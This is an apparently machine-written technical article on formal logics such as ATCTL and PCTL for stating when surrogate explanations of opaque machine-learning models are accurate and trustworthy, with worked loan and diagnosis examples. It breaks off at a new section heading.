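# Formal logics for stating when explanations of AI models are reliable

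## Opaque models, surrogates and the logic needed to describe them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that develops ways to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. Many of these models are opaque. A deep neural network computes its output from a very large number of numerical parameters, and reading them gives a person almost no idea why the network refused a loan or flagged an X-ray. One common remedy is to build a simpler model, called a surrogate model, that imitates the original, and to offer it as the explanation. The practice goes back at least to 1995, when Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik extracted decision trees from trained neural networks.

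A surrogate can imitate a model badly, and even a good imitation may not help its reader understand the model. Logicians have therefore built formal languages for stating when such an explanation is reliable, and algorithms for checking whether it is. In *Modelling accuracy and trustworthiness of explaining agents*, Termine, Primiero and D'Asaro say that nobody had clearly defined "accurate" and "trustworthy" for surrogates, and propose a logic, ATCTL, that expresses both as numbers. ATCTL and related logics take most of their formal tools from older logics of necessity, knowledge, time and probability.

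### Why explain one model with another

An explanation by surrogate involves a target model (the opaque model whose behaviour is to be explained), the surrogate, and a user who receives the explanation. Termine's doctoral dissertation from Milan, *Probabilistic Model Checking with Markov Models Semantics*, puts all three into one formal structure, on the ground that a surrogate's reliability depends on how well it imitates the target and how clear it is to the user. For example, a decision tree that satisfies a credit analyst may confuse an applicant.

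One reason to use a surrogate is that the target sometimes can't be examined directly. Termine and colleagues distinguish systems whose algorithm is known but hard to interpret from full black boxes, whose inner structure is unavailable. A surrogate works for both because it needs only the target's answers to queries. The other reason is to help non-experts understand the target. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, argues that the simplest surrogates, such as short rule lists and sparse decision trees, can give them a rough grasp of how a model works as a whole. He compares these surrogates to the toy models of physics or economics, except that a surrogate represents another model rather than the world.

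Surrogates only approximate the opaque models they are used to explain. *Task 3*, a checklist for developers from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, asks organisations to recognise that such tools do not give a full picture of an opaque model, and to say so to the people who receive the decisions. The checklist is part of *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute. The ICO put the guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025.

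### A loan model and its surrogate

Suppose a bank's model decides on loans from four yes/no features: proof of income (x1), savings (x2), a guarantor (x3) and long employment (x4). A string of ones and zeros in that order describes an applicant, so 1100 means an applicant with proof of income and savings but no guarantor or long employment. The target accepts if x1 holds and at least one of x2, x3 and x4 holds. The surrogate accepts whenever x1 holds.

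| Input (x1 x2 x3 x4) | Target | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| the 8 inputs with x1 = 0 | refuse | refuse |
| 1000 | refuse | accept |
| the other 7 inputs with x1 = 1 | accept | accept |

Each of the two is a Boolean classifier, a function that takes a row of yes/no values and returns yes or no. In symbols the target is x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ x3 ∨ x4), with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", and the surrogate is just x1. The target accepts 7 of the 16 possible inputs and the surrogate 8. They disagree only on 1000, the applicant with proof of income and nothing else. (Anyone who can read the target's formula has no need of a surrogate, of course. Imagine that the bank's staff can only submit applications and look at the answers.)

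The rule "accept if x1" is a global surrogate, because the bank offers it as an account of the target on every input. A local surrogate imitates the target only near one input. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe the procedure most local methods share: sample inputs around the case in question, run the target on each, optionally give closer samples more weight, and fit a simple model to the results. The neighbourhood of applicant 1100 can be taken as that input and the four that differ from it in one feature. The rule "accept if x1 and x2" matches the target on all five, while the global surrogate is wrong on one of them, 1000. Over all 16 inputs, however, the global surrogate matches the target on 15 and the local rule on only 13.

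A simpler rule can fit better over a smaller region, but the explanation then covers fewer inputs. There is no obvious right size for the region, and the choice can change the explanation. When Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted local surrogates to a small neural network, they found that, for the same input, one feature counted in favour of a class in the widest neighbourhood and against it in narrower ones.

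Feature scores are a different kind of explanation, in which each feature gets a number for how much it matters to the output. One crude score for the loan model counts how often flipping a feature changes the decision across the eight settings of the other features. Proof of income scores 7 out of 8, and each of the other features scores 1 out of 8. This ranks the features correctly, but a list of scores doesn't give a decision for a new application. A surrogate does, so one can check case by case whether it agrees with the target.

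In practice, surrogates and feature scores overlap. LIME, a popular method from 2016, fits a local linear surrogate and shows the user its coefficients, which look just like feature scores. Páez reserves the word "surrogate" for global models and classes LIME as a local method, along with SHAP, which divides an output among the features. Termine counts both global and local imitations as surrogates, and the logics of explanation reliability use the term in this wider sense.

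### Output fidelity and its two limits

The usual test of a surrogate is output fidelity, the share of inputs on which surrogate and target give the same output. For the loan pair it is 15/16, or about 94%. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes this test as common and includes a local version that uses only inputs near the case being explained. When the outputs are numbers, researchers use a measure of error instead. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), for instance, uses R², the proportion of the variation in the target's predictions that the surrogate's predictions account for. It also takes high fidelity as a sign that the explanation can be trusted to describe the target's local behaviour.

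A surrogate with perfect fidelity may still misdescribe how the target works, because fidelity compares only outputs. Suppose the bank's target uses points: three for proof of income, one for each other feature, and acceptance at four. The checklist "x1 and at least one of the others" agrees with it on all 16 inputs but describes steps that the target never takes. Imperfect surrogates can also have the same fidelity but mislead in different ways. The rule "accept if x1 and either x2 or x3" differs from the target only on 1001, so its fidelity is 15/16, the same as that of the earlier surrogate, "accept if x1". An applicant who reads the earlier surrogate will wrongly conclude that proof of income is enough, while one who reads the other rule will wrongly conclude that long employment never helps.

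The effect also appears in real data. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted local surrogates to a model trained on census records and varied only how the neighbourhood was sampled. Shuffling all the feature columns changed which feature ranked as most important in 20.4% of cases, and drawing a new sample by the same procedure changed it in 8%. The average squared disagreement with the target hardly changed (0.00642 before the shuffle, 0.00656 after). One response is to compare more than outputs. *Beyond Prediction Similarity* proposes ShapGAP, which compares the SHAP explanations of surrogate and target. Termine and colleagues compare the states that the two models reach, and define accuracy as the overlap between two sets of such states, measured by the Jaccard index.

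Fidelity also depends on which inputs one tests. The figure of 15/16 gives every input equal weight, but real applicants are not spread evenly across the inputs. If a third of them look like 1000, the surrogate is wrong about a third of them. If the bank tests it only on applications that the target accepted, fidelity is 1. Burger expresses overall disagreement as an average of the disagreement in each region, weighted by how many test inputs fall there. In an experiment with a small neural network and 50 inputs to explain, the mean squared disagreement was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the explained input, where only 4.3% of the test samples lay. All 50 inputs were near the boundary between the two classes, where the target is probably hard for a simple surrogate to match. The gap may therefore be smaller elsewhere, but people near the boundary are the ones most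 likely to ask for an explanation.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found the same dependence in house prices. A linear surrogate of a network had a fidelity (measured by R²) of about 0.65 on homes in the middle and top of the income range, but only 0.289 on the lowest tenth. Eshbaugh also warns that high fidelity to a network does not guarantee accurate predictions. On medical insurance costs, a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.92 predicted the actual costs less accurately (R² of 0.67) than either the network (0.87) or an ordinary linear model fitted without the network (0.78). The logics of surrogate reliability concern a surrogate's agreement with its target, not its accuracy about the world.

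### Possible worlds and what a user knows

A statement such as "proof of income is enough" is about many inputs at once. Modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly", interprets such statements using possible worlds. A Kripke model consists of a set of worlds, a record of what is true at each, and an accessibility relation that links some worlds to others. "Necessarily φ", written □φ, is true at a world if φ is true at every world accessible from it. "Possibly φ", written ◇φ, is true at a world if φ is true at one or more of the worlds accessible from it.

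Let the worlds be the 16 loan inputs, with every world accessible from every world. Then "Necessarily, whoever the target accepts has proof of income" is true. The converse, "Necessarily, the target accepts whoever has proof of income", is false because the target does not accept the applicant in world 1000, who has proof of income.

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, keeps this definition but changes what the links mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) describes a widespread reading in which two worlds are linked for an agent when the agent cannot tell them apart using the information it has. Agent a then knows φ, written K_a φ, if φ is true at every world that a cannot distinguish from the actual one.

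Suppose Ana, a clerk, can see only an applicant's income and savings. If the applicant is 1100, she cannot rule out 1101, 1110 or 1111, but the target accepts all four, so she knows that it accepts this applicant. If the applicant is 1010, the target also accepts, but Ana does not know this because she cannot rule out 1000, which the target rejects.

More links therefore mean less knowledge, although "accessible" may suggest the opposite. The example also assumes that Ana knows the target's rule, because the rule is the same in all 16 worlds and she is ignorant only about the applicant. Describing someone who does not know how the model decides requires worlds that differ in the classifier as well as in the input.

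Groups can know things in more than one way. Add Ben, who sees income, guarantor and employment but not savings.

Distributed knowledge is what the members of a group would know if they pooled their information. Formally, a world remains possible for the group only if no member can rule it out, so the group's relation is the intersection of the individual ones. At 1000, Ana cannot rule out 1010 and Ben cannot rule out 1100, and neither knows that the target refuses. Together they see all four features, so the refusal is distributed knowledge.

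Common knowledge is much more demanding. It requires that everybody knows φ, that everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Aspects of Multi-Modal Logic* defines φ as common knowledge at a world if φ holds at every world reachable from it by a finite chain of links, where each link can belong to any member of the group. At 1110, Ana and Ben each know that the target accepts. But for all Ana knows, the applicant is 1100, and in that case Ben could not exclude 1000, which the target rejects. So Ana does not know that Ben knows, and the acceptance is not common knowledge.

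The surrogate's verdict, by contrast, is common knowledge for every applicant, because both clerks see x1. This includes applicant 1000, for whom the surrogate's verdict differs from the target's. How easy it is to know what the surrogate does is therefore a separate matter from how closely it matches the target.

### Markov chains, time and automatic checking

The steps behind an output can matter, as the points model suggested, but nothing so far describes them. Termine represents both target and surrogate as discrete-time Markov chains, which move from state to state in discrete steps, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the present state. A one-shot loan decision is a trivial case in which the chain moves from each input with probability 1 to "accept" or "refuse" and stays there.

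For something less trivial, take a message channel that Termine uses as an example. From "start" the chain always moves to "try". From "try" it moves to "delivered" with probability 0.9 and to "lost" with probability 0.1. A lost message leads back to "try", and a delivered one back to "start". (Termine's prose puts the chance of loss at 0.9, but the calculations use 0.1.)

The hitting probability of a set of states is the chance of ever reaching it. Call it h(s) for a chain that begins in state s. If s is already in the set, h(s) = 1. Otherwise h(s) is the average of the hitting probabilities of the possible next states, weighted by the chance of moving to each:

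h(s) = Σ T(s, s′) · h(s′)

where T(s, s′) is the probability of a move from s to s′. For "lost", this gives h(try) = 0.1 + 0.9 · h(delivered). Since "delivered" leads to "start" and "start" to "try", all three have the same value h, and h = 0.1 + 0.9h has the solution h = 1. Sooner or later the channel loses a message. When the equations have several solutions, the smallest non-negative one is correct. In the loan chain, the equation for reaching "accept" from "refuse" only requires that h(refuse) equal itself, which any number satisfies, and the right answer is 0.

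Temporal operators describe the paths a chain may take. "Next φ" is true of a path if φ holds after one step. "φ until ψ" is true if ψ holds at some point and φ holds at every step before then. "Eventually ψ" is the special case of "φ until ψ" where φ is always true. From "try", the probability of "next lost" is 0.1. From "start", the probability of "not lost until delivered" is 0.9.

PCTL, short for Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic, attaches probabilities to these operators. Hansson and Jonsson introduced it in 1994. A PCTL formula can state that the probability of losing a message within seven steps is at most 0.25:

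P≤0.25 (true until≤7 lost)

At "start" that probability is 0.19, so the formula is true there. At "try" it is 0.271 and the formula is false.

A property can hold with probability 1 without holding on every path, and this affects every logic built on PCTL. Termine treats the two conditions as equivalent, but the channel is a counterexample. It eventually loses a message with probability 1, yet there is a path of probability zero on which every message arrives. In ATCTL, a "surely reachable" state must have a hitting probability of 1, but there may still be paths that never reach it.

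Model checking automatically tests whether a formula is true in a given model. The algorithm splits the formula into its parts, finds the states where the smallest parts hold, and works upwards to the whole. For the formula above, it first finds the state "lost", then computes each state's chance of reaching it within seven steps, and finally keeps the states where this chance is at most 0.25, which are "start" and "delivered".

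The technique is mature. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys 25 years of uses, from airbags and pacemakers to a Bluetooth study with models of more than ten billion states, and names PRISM and Storm among the established tools. But model checking only checks the chain, which someone has to supply. Where the algorithm is known, Termine and colleagues would derive the chain by abstracting from it. For a full black box, they would estimate the chain from a large number of observed inputs and outputs. This brings back much of the earlier problem, because the result depends on which inputs someone tried.

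### Questions for a logic of explanation

With these tools one can ask three questions about an explanation. The first is whether the surrogate matches the target model. In the loan example, it does except on input 1000. The second is whether the reason given guarantees the decision. Proof of income alone does not guarantee that the target accepts, but proof of income together with savings does. Because neither can be dropped, logicians call the pair an abductive explanation. The third is whether the user knows or understands any of this, which some philosophers make part of the definition of opacity. An applicant with input 1000 who is told "you need proof of income" may understand the surrogate perfectly and still not know why the bank refused the loan.

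## Accuracy and trustworthiness of a surrogate model

ATCTL (Computation Tree Logic for Accuracy and Trustworthiness), which Termine and colleagues published in 2021, extends PCTL with operators for the two measures. A formula can state, for instance, that a surrogate explains some property of the target with an accuracy of at least 0.75.

Termine and colleagues accept output fidelity as a useful measure of observable behaviour, but find it less suited to checking abstract properties, such as whether a system is bound to end up in a particular kind of state. Termine later adds that a fidelity score is an experimental result, so its reliability depends on the number of runs. An ATCTL check instead goes through the states of both models and compares the ones that each is certain to reach.

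### The language and its models

The logic has three kinds of formula. State formulas (φ) describe a state of one model, path formulas (ψ) describe a run of that model, and ε-formulas compare surrogates with the target:

φ ::= ⊤ | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | P∇b ψ

ψ ::= ○φ | φ U φ | φ U≤t φ

ε ::= A^e∇h φ | T^e∇h φ | CA^Γ∇h φ | DA^Γ∇h φ | CT^Γ∇h φ | DT^Γ∇h φ

Here ⊤ is true everywhere, p is a label such as "accept", ○ is "next" and U is "until". The sign ∇ stands for any of <, ≤, =, ≥ and >, and b and h are numbers from 0 to 1. The formula A^e≥0.75 φ means surrogate e explains φ with an accuracy of at least 0.75, and T^e is the corresponding operator for trustworthiness. The four operators that begin with C or D concern a group Γ of surrogates.

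In this grammar, an ε-formula can contain a φ-formula but not the reverse, so no single formula can state that a surrogate is both accurate and trustworthy. This is only an inconvenience, because one can check the two formulas separately at the same state. Negation is not a problem either, since "not at least 0.75" means "less than 0.75".

The ban on nesting matters more, because a bank might want to know whether the surrogate stays accurate at every later stage of an application, and ATCTL has no formula for that. To allow nesting, one would have to decide whether the new formula is about the target's future or the surrogate's. The computation looks easy, because the algorithm already finds all the states where an ε-formula is true, and one could add that set to the models as a new label.

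A model of the logic contains one target M and a finite set of surrogates, which Termine and colleagues call explaining agents. All of them are Markov chains over the same finite set of states. Each has its own transition probabilities, starting probabilities and labels, so a surrogate can differ from the target in where the process goes and in what is true in a given state. The two measures always refer to one chosen state and do not use the starting probabilities.

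### From surely reached states to two scores

To score a surrogate on a property φ from a state s, one first finds the states where φ is true in the target, and keeps those that the target reaches from s with a hitting probability of 1. Call this set Φ_M. Doing the same in the surrogate's chain gives Φ_e. The state s counts as reached from itself, so it belongs to either set whenever φ is true there. The scores are:

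accuracy = |Φ_M ∩ Φ_e| / |Φ_M ∪ Φ_e|

trustworthiness = |Φ_M ∩ Φ_e| / |Φ_e|

Accuracy is the Jaccard index of the surrogate's and the target's sets of states, and trustworthiness is the share of the surrogate's states that are also in the target's set. If both sets are empty, accuracy is 1 by convention. If the surrogate's set is empty, trustworthiness is 0.

Accuracy can't exceed trustworthiness unless both sets are empty, because the union of the sets is at least as large as Φ_e. Apart from that case, a surrogate that passes an accuracy test of 0.75 also passes a trustworthiness test of 0.75. A surrogate with high trustworthiness and low accuracy reaches few states that the target doesn't reach, but misses many that the target does.

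In the loan example each input leads in one step to "accept" or "refuse". For the property "accept", each set is either {accept} or empty, and the surrogate "accept if x1" gets these scores:

| Input | Target | Surrogate | Accuracy | Trustworthiness (2021) | Trustworthiness (dissertation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the 8 inputs with x1 = 0 | refuse | refuse | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1000 | refuse | accept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
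| the other 7 inputs with x1 = 1 | accept | accept | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Accuracy here is 1 where the outputs agree and 0 where they don't, so its average over the 16 inputs is 15/16, the same as the output fidelity. For a deterministic classifier that decides in one step, ATCTL's accuracy about the verdict therefore gives no more information than comparing the outputs. It also doesn't show whether the surrogate's reason for a verdict holds for the target.

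The 2021 trustworthiness scores look wrong in the first row, where the surrogate gets a trustworthiness of 0 even though the two models agree about eight applicants and its accuracy is 1. Termine's dissertation instead sets trustworthiness to 1 when the surrogate set is empty. This fits the usual practice in logic, where "all As are Bs" is true if there are no As. However, a surrogate that rejects everybody now has perfect trustworthiness for "accept" on every input, and the problem shows only in its accuracy, which is 0 on the seven inputs that the target accepts.

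Intermediate states can affect accuracy when a decision takes several steps. For applicant 1100, the version of the target that gives three points for proof of income and one for each other feature could go from the input to "three points", "four points" and "accept". The checklist that agrees with it on every input could go from the same input to "income confirmed", "second item confirmed" and "accept". For the property "accept", the checklist's accuracy is 1. For ⊤, which every state satisfies, accuracy is 1/3 because the two chains share two of their six distinct states, although output fidelity is 1.

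However, the accuracy depends on how the modeller defines the states, which must be the same for both models. If the modeller treats "three points" and "income confirmed" as one state, and "four points" and "second item confirmed" as another, the accuracy rises from 1/3 to 1. The logic does not determine which choice is right. Termine also writes that surrogates usually resemble their targets only in how they map inputs to outputs, and "already differ quite a lot at the level of design". If so, a detailed comparison of steps would give nearly every surrogate a low score, including useful ones.

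### A patient and sixteen states

Termine and colleagues illustrate the logic with an invented classifier that predicts schizophrenia from a patient's gender, genetic disposition and related psychiatric disorders. Each combination of these three labels and the diagnosis, p, is a state, which gives 16 states, s0 to s15. The patient starts in s0, as a man with the genetic disposition and a related disorder but no diagnosis. According to the text, s12 is the only state that satisfies m, the label for "male". The m seems to be a slip for p, since s0 also has the label m and the example needs a state with the diagnosis.

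The property to explain is P=1 (⊤ U p), which means the chain eventually reaches the diagnosis with probability 1. The accuracy at s0 must be at least 0.75.

From s0 the target stays put or moves to s1, s2 or s3, with probability 0.25 each. Every route ends in the group s6, s11 and s12, which the target never leaves. From s6 it moves to s11 or s12, from s11 it stays or moves to s12, and from s12 it stays or returns to s6, so it reaches all three states with probability 1. It visits s13 with probability only 2/9, because it must leave s0 for s3 (probability 1/3) and then leave s3 for s7 or s8 (probability 2/3).

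The surrogate's transition matrix differs from the target's in two rows. The target always moves from s2 to s6, while the surrogate stays in s2 with probability 0.5. From s6, the surrogate returns to s2 with probability 0.5, which the target never does. State s2 therefore joins the group of states that the surrogate never leaves once it enters.

| | Surely reached from s0 |
|---|---|
| Target | s0, s6, s11, s12 |
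| Surrogate | s0, s2, s6, s11, s12 |

Both chains reach s12 with probability 1 from every state, so all 16 states satisfy the property in both models and none is removed from the sets. Four of the five states are in both sets, so accuracy and trustworthiness are both 4/5. This accuracy is above the required 0.75, which agrees with the paper's verdict, though the paper doesn't give a number. For the simpler property p, which means "has the diagnosis" rather than "is sure to get the diagnosis", each set contains only s12 and both scores are 1.

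Termine's dissertation reprints the two matrices with different labels, starts from s4 and gives an accuracy of 3/7, or 0.4286. It gets this figure by treating every state of the surrogate as surely leading to a diagnosis. But the printed labels put p only at s9, s10, s14 and s15, and the surrogate can get stuck among s2, s6, s11 and s12, where nobody has the diagnosis. When this is corrected, the same eight states satisfy the property in both models. The two sets compared for accuracy are then both {s4, s9, s10}, so accuracy is 1. The printed trustworthiness, 8/16, has a further error: it is calculated from all the states that satisfy the property instead of only the surely reached ones. The correct value is also 1.

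### The checking algorithm

Mistakes like these are a good reason to leave the work to a program, and Termine and colleagues have published one in Python. To check A^e≥0.75 φ, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. As in ordinary PCTL model checking, it finds the states where φ is true, separately for the target and the surrogate.
2. It picks a state s. For every state where φ is true in the target, it computes the hitting probability from s and keeps the state if the result is 1.
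3. It does the same with the surrogate's chain.
4. It counts the shared states and the states in either set, divides, and compares the result with 0.75. If s passes, it goes on a list.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for every other state. The formula is true at s0 if s0 is on the final list.

For a group of surrogates, the algorithm runs step 3 once for each member. It finds the hitting probabilities by solving linear equations, which takes time polynomial in the number of states, and the rest is counting. The total time is therefore polynomial in the number of states and the size of the group. In the patient example, the algorithm tests at most 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of states for each model.

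Checking whether a hitting probability equals 1 does not require solving equations, because the answer depends only on which transitions are possible. An appendix to *Faster Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes with Low Treewidth* (2013) proves this kind of result for Markov decision processes, which are Markov chains with added choices. The process is certain to reach a goal only if there is a path to it and the process can never enter a state from which the goal is no longer certain. A search through the graph of possible transitions can check both conditions.

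The comparison of surely reached states therefore does not depend on the size of any non-zero probability. If the surrogate returned from s6 to s2 with a probability of one in a million instead of one half, its accuracy would still be 4/5. The sizes matter only if φ contains a threshold.

### Which way trustworthiness runs

The 2021 paper and the dissertation contain three different ideas of trustworthiness. The paper's introduction calls a surrogate trustworthy if people can explain the surrogate's own behaviour, which is close to what the dissertation calls transparency. The formula in both texts gives the share of the surrogate's states that the target also reaches. The dissertation's prose describes the reverse, the probability that the surrogate shows a behaviour given that the target shows it.

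In the patient example, the formula gives 4/5 and the prose gives 1, because the surrogate reaches s2 as well as everything the target reaches. Counting across applicants shows the same asymmetry in the loan models. The surrogate accepts 8 inputs, including all 7 that the target accepts, so the two shares are 7/8 and 1. Machine-learning researchers call the first share precision and the second recall.

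The formula seems the better choice for an explanation. Someone who reads the surrogate's rule and finds "accept" wants to know whether the bank will accept, and 7/8 is how often it does. The reverse share is also easy to inflate, since it is 1 for a surrogate that accepts everybody. But a surrogate can score high on the formula by rarely accepting, as long as it is right when it does. Both faults lower accuracy, which is a reason to rely on accuracy when only one score is available.

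### Near-certain outcomes

Requiring a hitting probability of exactly 1 causes a more serious problem. Suppose the bank's target accepts an applicant with probability 0.99. "Accept" is then not reached with probability 1, so the target's set is empty. A surrogate that always accepts this applicant gets an accuracy of 0. A surrogate that accepts the applicant with probability 0.01 also has an empty set, so it gets an accuracy of 1 by the convention for two empty sets.

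The verbal definition seems more sensible than the formula. It describes trustworthiness as the probability that the target will eventually reach a state with the property, provided that the surrogate surely does. This should give 0.99 for the surrogate that always accepts. The formula gives 0 because it counts states without using the target's probability of reaching them.

Choosing the property carefully solves part of the problem. Instead of "accept", one can use P≥0.9 (⊤ U accept), which means that the chance of eventual acceptance is at least 0.9. The applicant's starting state satisfies this property in the target but not in the surrogate that accepts with probability 0.01, and that surrogate's accuracy correctly falls to 0. But the surrogate that always accepts now scores only 1/2, because its set contains the starting state and "accept", whereas the target's contains only the starting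 state.

Researchers in probabilistic verification have long used graded measures that avoid this. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, describe the most widely studied one, the bisimilarity distance. It takes every formula of a certain logic with values between 0 and 1, compares the value at one state with the value at another, and reports the largest gap. States that behave identically have distance 0. For the random loan decision the two approaches give almost opposite results:

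| Target's chance of accepting | Surrogate's chance of accepting | ATCTL accuracy for "accept" | Bisimilarity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.98 |

In chains that run for a long time, a tiny change in a transition probability can make the bisimilarity distance jump. Fatmi and colleagues discuss an example with two coins, one that always shows heads and one that has a small chance ε of showing tails at each toss. If ε is 0, the distance between them is 0. For any larger ε, the second coin eventually shows tails with probability 1, and the distance jumps to 1. Fatmi and colleagues consider this a serious drawback because, in practice, people usually estimate transition probabilities from data. They propose a stricter kind of equivalence, which holds only between states whose distance stays small under any small change to the probabilities, and give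 a polynomial-time algorithm for finding such pairs.

ATCTL's accuracy is fragile in the same way, because it can change with a transition that no realistic number of observations could rule out. If the target in the patient example had a one-in-a-million chance of moving from s12 to s13, the chain would still reach the diagnosis with probability 1 from everywhere, but it would also reach s13 with probability 1. The two models would then share four states out of six, so accuracy would drop from 0.8 to about 0.67 and the surrogate would fail the test.

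### Groups of surrogates

A bank might offer several surrogates, and ATCTL can score them together in two ways. Common accuracy compares the target's set with the union of the surrogates' sets, and distributed accuracy compares it with their intersection. Common and distributed trustworthiness also use the union and the intersection, respectively.

The rules "accept if x1" and "accept if x1 and either x2 or x3" show how common and distributed accuracy differ. For applicant 1001, the target and the first rule give "accept" and the second rule gives "refuse". For the property "accept", the union is {accept} and the intersection is empty, so common accuracy is 1 and distributed accuracy is 0. For applicant 1000, the target and the second rule give "refuse" and the first rule gives "accept", so common accuracy is 0 and distributed accuracy is 1. In effect, the group accepts under the common score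 if any member accepts, and under the distributed score only if all do.

Termine and colleagues introduce these operators by a loose analogy with common and distributed knowledge. If something is common knowledge in a group, each member knows it, but common accuracy does not imply that each surrogate is as accurate. For example, if two surrogates each surely reach a different half of the target's states and no others, each has an accuracy of 1/2, but their common accuracy is 1. The difference arises because epistemic logic takes the union of accessibility relations, where extra links always mean less knowledge, while common accuracy takes the union of reached states, where extra states may raise or lower the score.

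The group scores also depend on how the property is phrased, so a report of a group score needs to state the exact property. For a single deterministic surrogate, accuracy about "accept" and accuracy about "refuse" are always the same. But for the pair of rules at 1001, common accuracy is 1 for "accept" and 0 for "refuse", because one of the rules reaches "refuse" and the target doesn't.

### What it takes to turn a network into a Markov chain

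All of this requires a Markov chain for the target, which can be enormous for a real network. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) shows that a language model with a vocabulary of T tokens (words or parts of words) and a context window of K tokens is equivalent to a Markov chain with on the order of T^K states. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000, that is about 10^4,699 states. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states is impractical at that size.

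Most of those states are meaningless strings of words that no user would type. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) therefore proposes a smaller effective size, on the order of T × b^(K−1), where b is the number of words that can plausibly follow a given context. But even with b = 10, the same model would have more than 10^1,000 states.

The alternative is a coarser chain that groups many of the network's states together. Researchers tried this on recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry an internal state along. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (2019) combines clustering with a learning algorithm to extract a probabilistic automaton, a small state machine with probabilities on its transitions. *DeepCruiser* (2018) runs the training inputs through the network, records the trace each one leaves, and builds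 an abstract model from the traces. The amount of computation the abstraction step needs depends on the number of traces.

*DeepCruiser* produces a Markov decision process, because the network's next state depends on both its present state and the next input. ATCTL covers only Markov chains, and Termine and colleagues leave decision processes to future work. One could turn the decision process into a chain by assuming a typical stream of inputs, but the surrogate's score would then depend on that assumption, much as output fidelity depends on the choice of test inputs.

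Extracted models can also have extra or missing transitions. The abstraction in *DeepCruiser* is designed to cover more than the observed behaviour, so it may contain transitions that the network never makes. A finite set of traces can also miss rare transitions. Sure reachability depends on which transitions exist, so either error can change an ATCTL score, as the extra step from s12 to s13 did.

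A small chain extracted from a network is itself a surrogate, because it is a simpler model that imitates the network. ATCTL then compares one surrogate with another, and a good score may not hold for the network. Suppose the chain surely reaches ten states with some property and the network surely reaches only nine of them. The chain's trustworthiness is 0.9. A further surrogate that surely reaches only the tenth state has a trustworthiness of 1 relative to the chain and 0 relative to the network.

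Accuracy is safer in this respect, because 1 minus the Jaccard index satisfies the triangle inequality. If the chain matches the network with an accuracy of 0.9, and the surrogate matches the chain with 0.9, then the surrogate matches the network with at least 0.8. However, computing the first figure requires the chain that was too large to build. An ATCTL score for a sizable network therefore depends on an abstraction that someone has to justify by other means, most obviously by output fidelity.

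### Later work on trustworthy probabilistic systems

The Milan group has since developed other logics of trustworthiness that start from observed frequencies or output probabilities and need no chain. *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system* (D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero, 2022) treats trust as a statistical test. Its proof system, TPTND, has expressions for the intended probability of an output, the number of trials and the observed frequency. A process counts as trustworthy if the observed frequency falls within a confidence interval that reflects an acceptable rate of error. Suppose a coin lands heads 30 times in 100 tosses. A fair coin lands heads between 40 and 60 times in about 96% of series of that length, so at the usual error rate of 5% one would not trust this coin to be fair.

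Here a probability of 0.99 is close to 1, as it should be. But TPTND measures a process against an intended probability, whereas a surrogate has to match another model. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, take up that comparison. They cite ATCTL as an approach to surrogate explanations, but their own subject is copies, meaning systems that result from changing either the learning algorithm or the training data. Their opening example is a bank that retunes its credit-scoring model and retrains it for a local branch. They define four grades of trustworthy copy, each for a single input and, except in the strictest grade, for a chosen set of relevant outputs:

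| Grade | What the copy's output probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Justifiably trustworthy | equal to the original's for every output |
| Equally trustworthy | equal to the original's for the relevant outputs |
| Weakly trustworthy | at least as high as the original's for the relevant outputs, with the same outputs possible in both systems |
| Almost trustworthy | at least as high as the original's for the relevant outputs |

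Weak and almost trustworthiness follow a precautionary principle and allow a copy to deviate from the original model in one direction only. Ceragioli and Primiero give the example of diagnostic software for hepatitis. A copy that slightly overestimates the probability of moderate to extreme disease may be good enough if doctors use it to decide on further tests.

These definitions are for copies, but the same comparisons also work for the random loan decision. Suppose the target accepts an applicant with probability 0.99 and the surrogate always accepts them. The surrogate is then almost trustworthy regarding "accept", whereas ATCTL gave it an accuracy of 0. It isn't weakly trustworthy, because it can't refuse the applicant and the target can.

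However, the definitions do not limit the size of the overestimate. If the target accepts with probability 0.01 and the surrogate with 0.99, the surrogate is both weakly and almost trustworthy regarding "accept", even though it would badly mislead an applicant. Protecting applicants from false hope requires naming "refuse" as the relevant output, and the surrogate then fails because its probability of refusal is far too low. If every output counts as relevant, the four grades coincide, because probabilities add up to 1 and the surrogate can only overestimate one by underestimating another.

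Ceragioli and Primiero also study copies of copies. Each grade carries over along a chain of copies as long as the relevant outputs stay the same, unlike ATCTL's trustworthiness, which is a share. But quality lost in copying may never return. For example, one can start from two systems with identical output probabilities and make an endless series of almost trustworthy copies of each, such that the two series never match again.

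These grades depend only on the probabilities of outputs, so they omit the comparison of intermediate states that ATCTL was meant to provide. For example, the points-based loan model and the checklist would satisfy the strictest grade on all 16 inputs.

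## Transparency to a user and explanatory power

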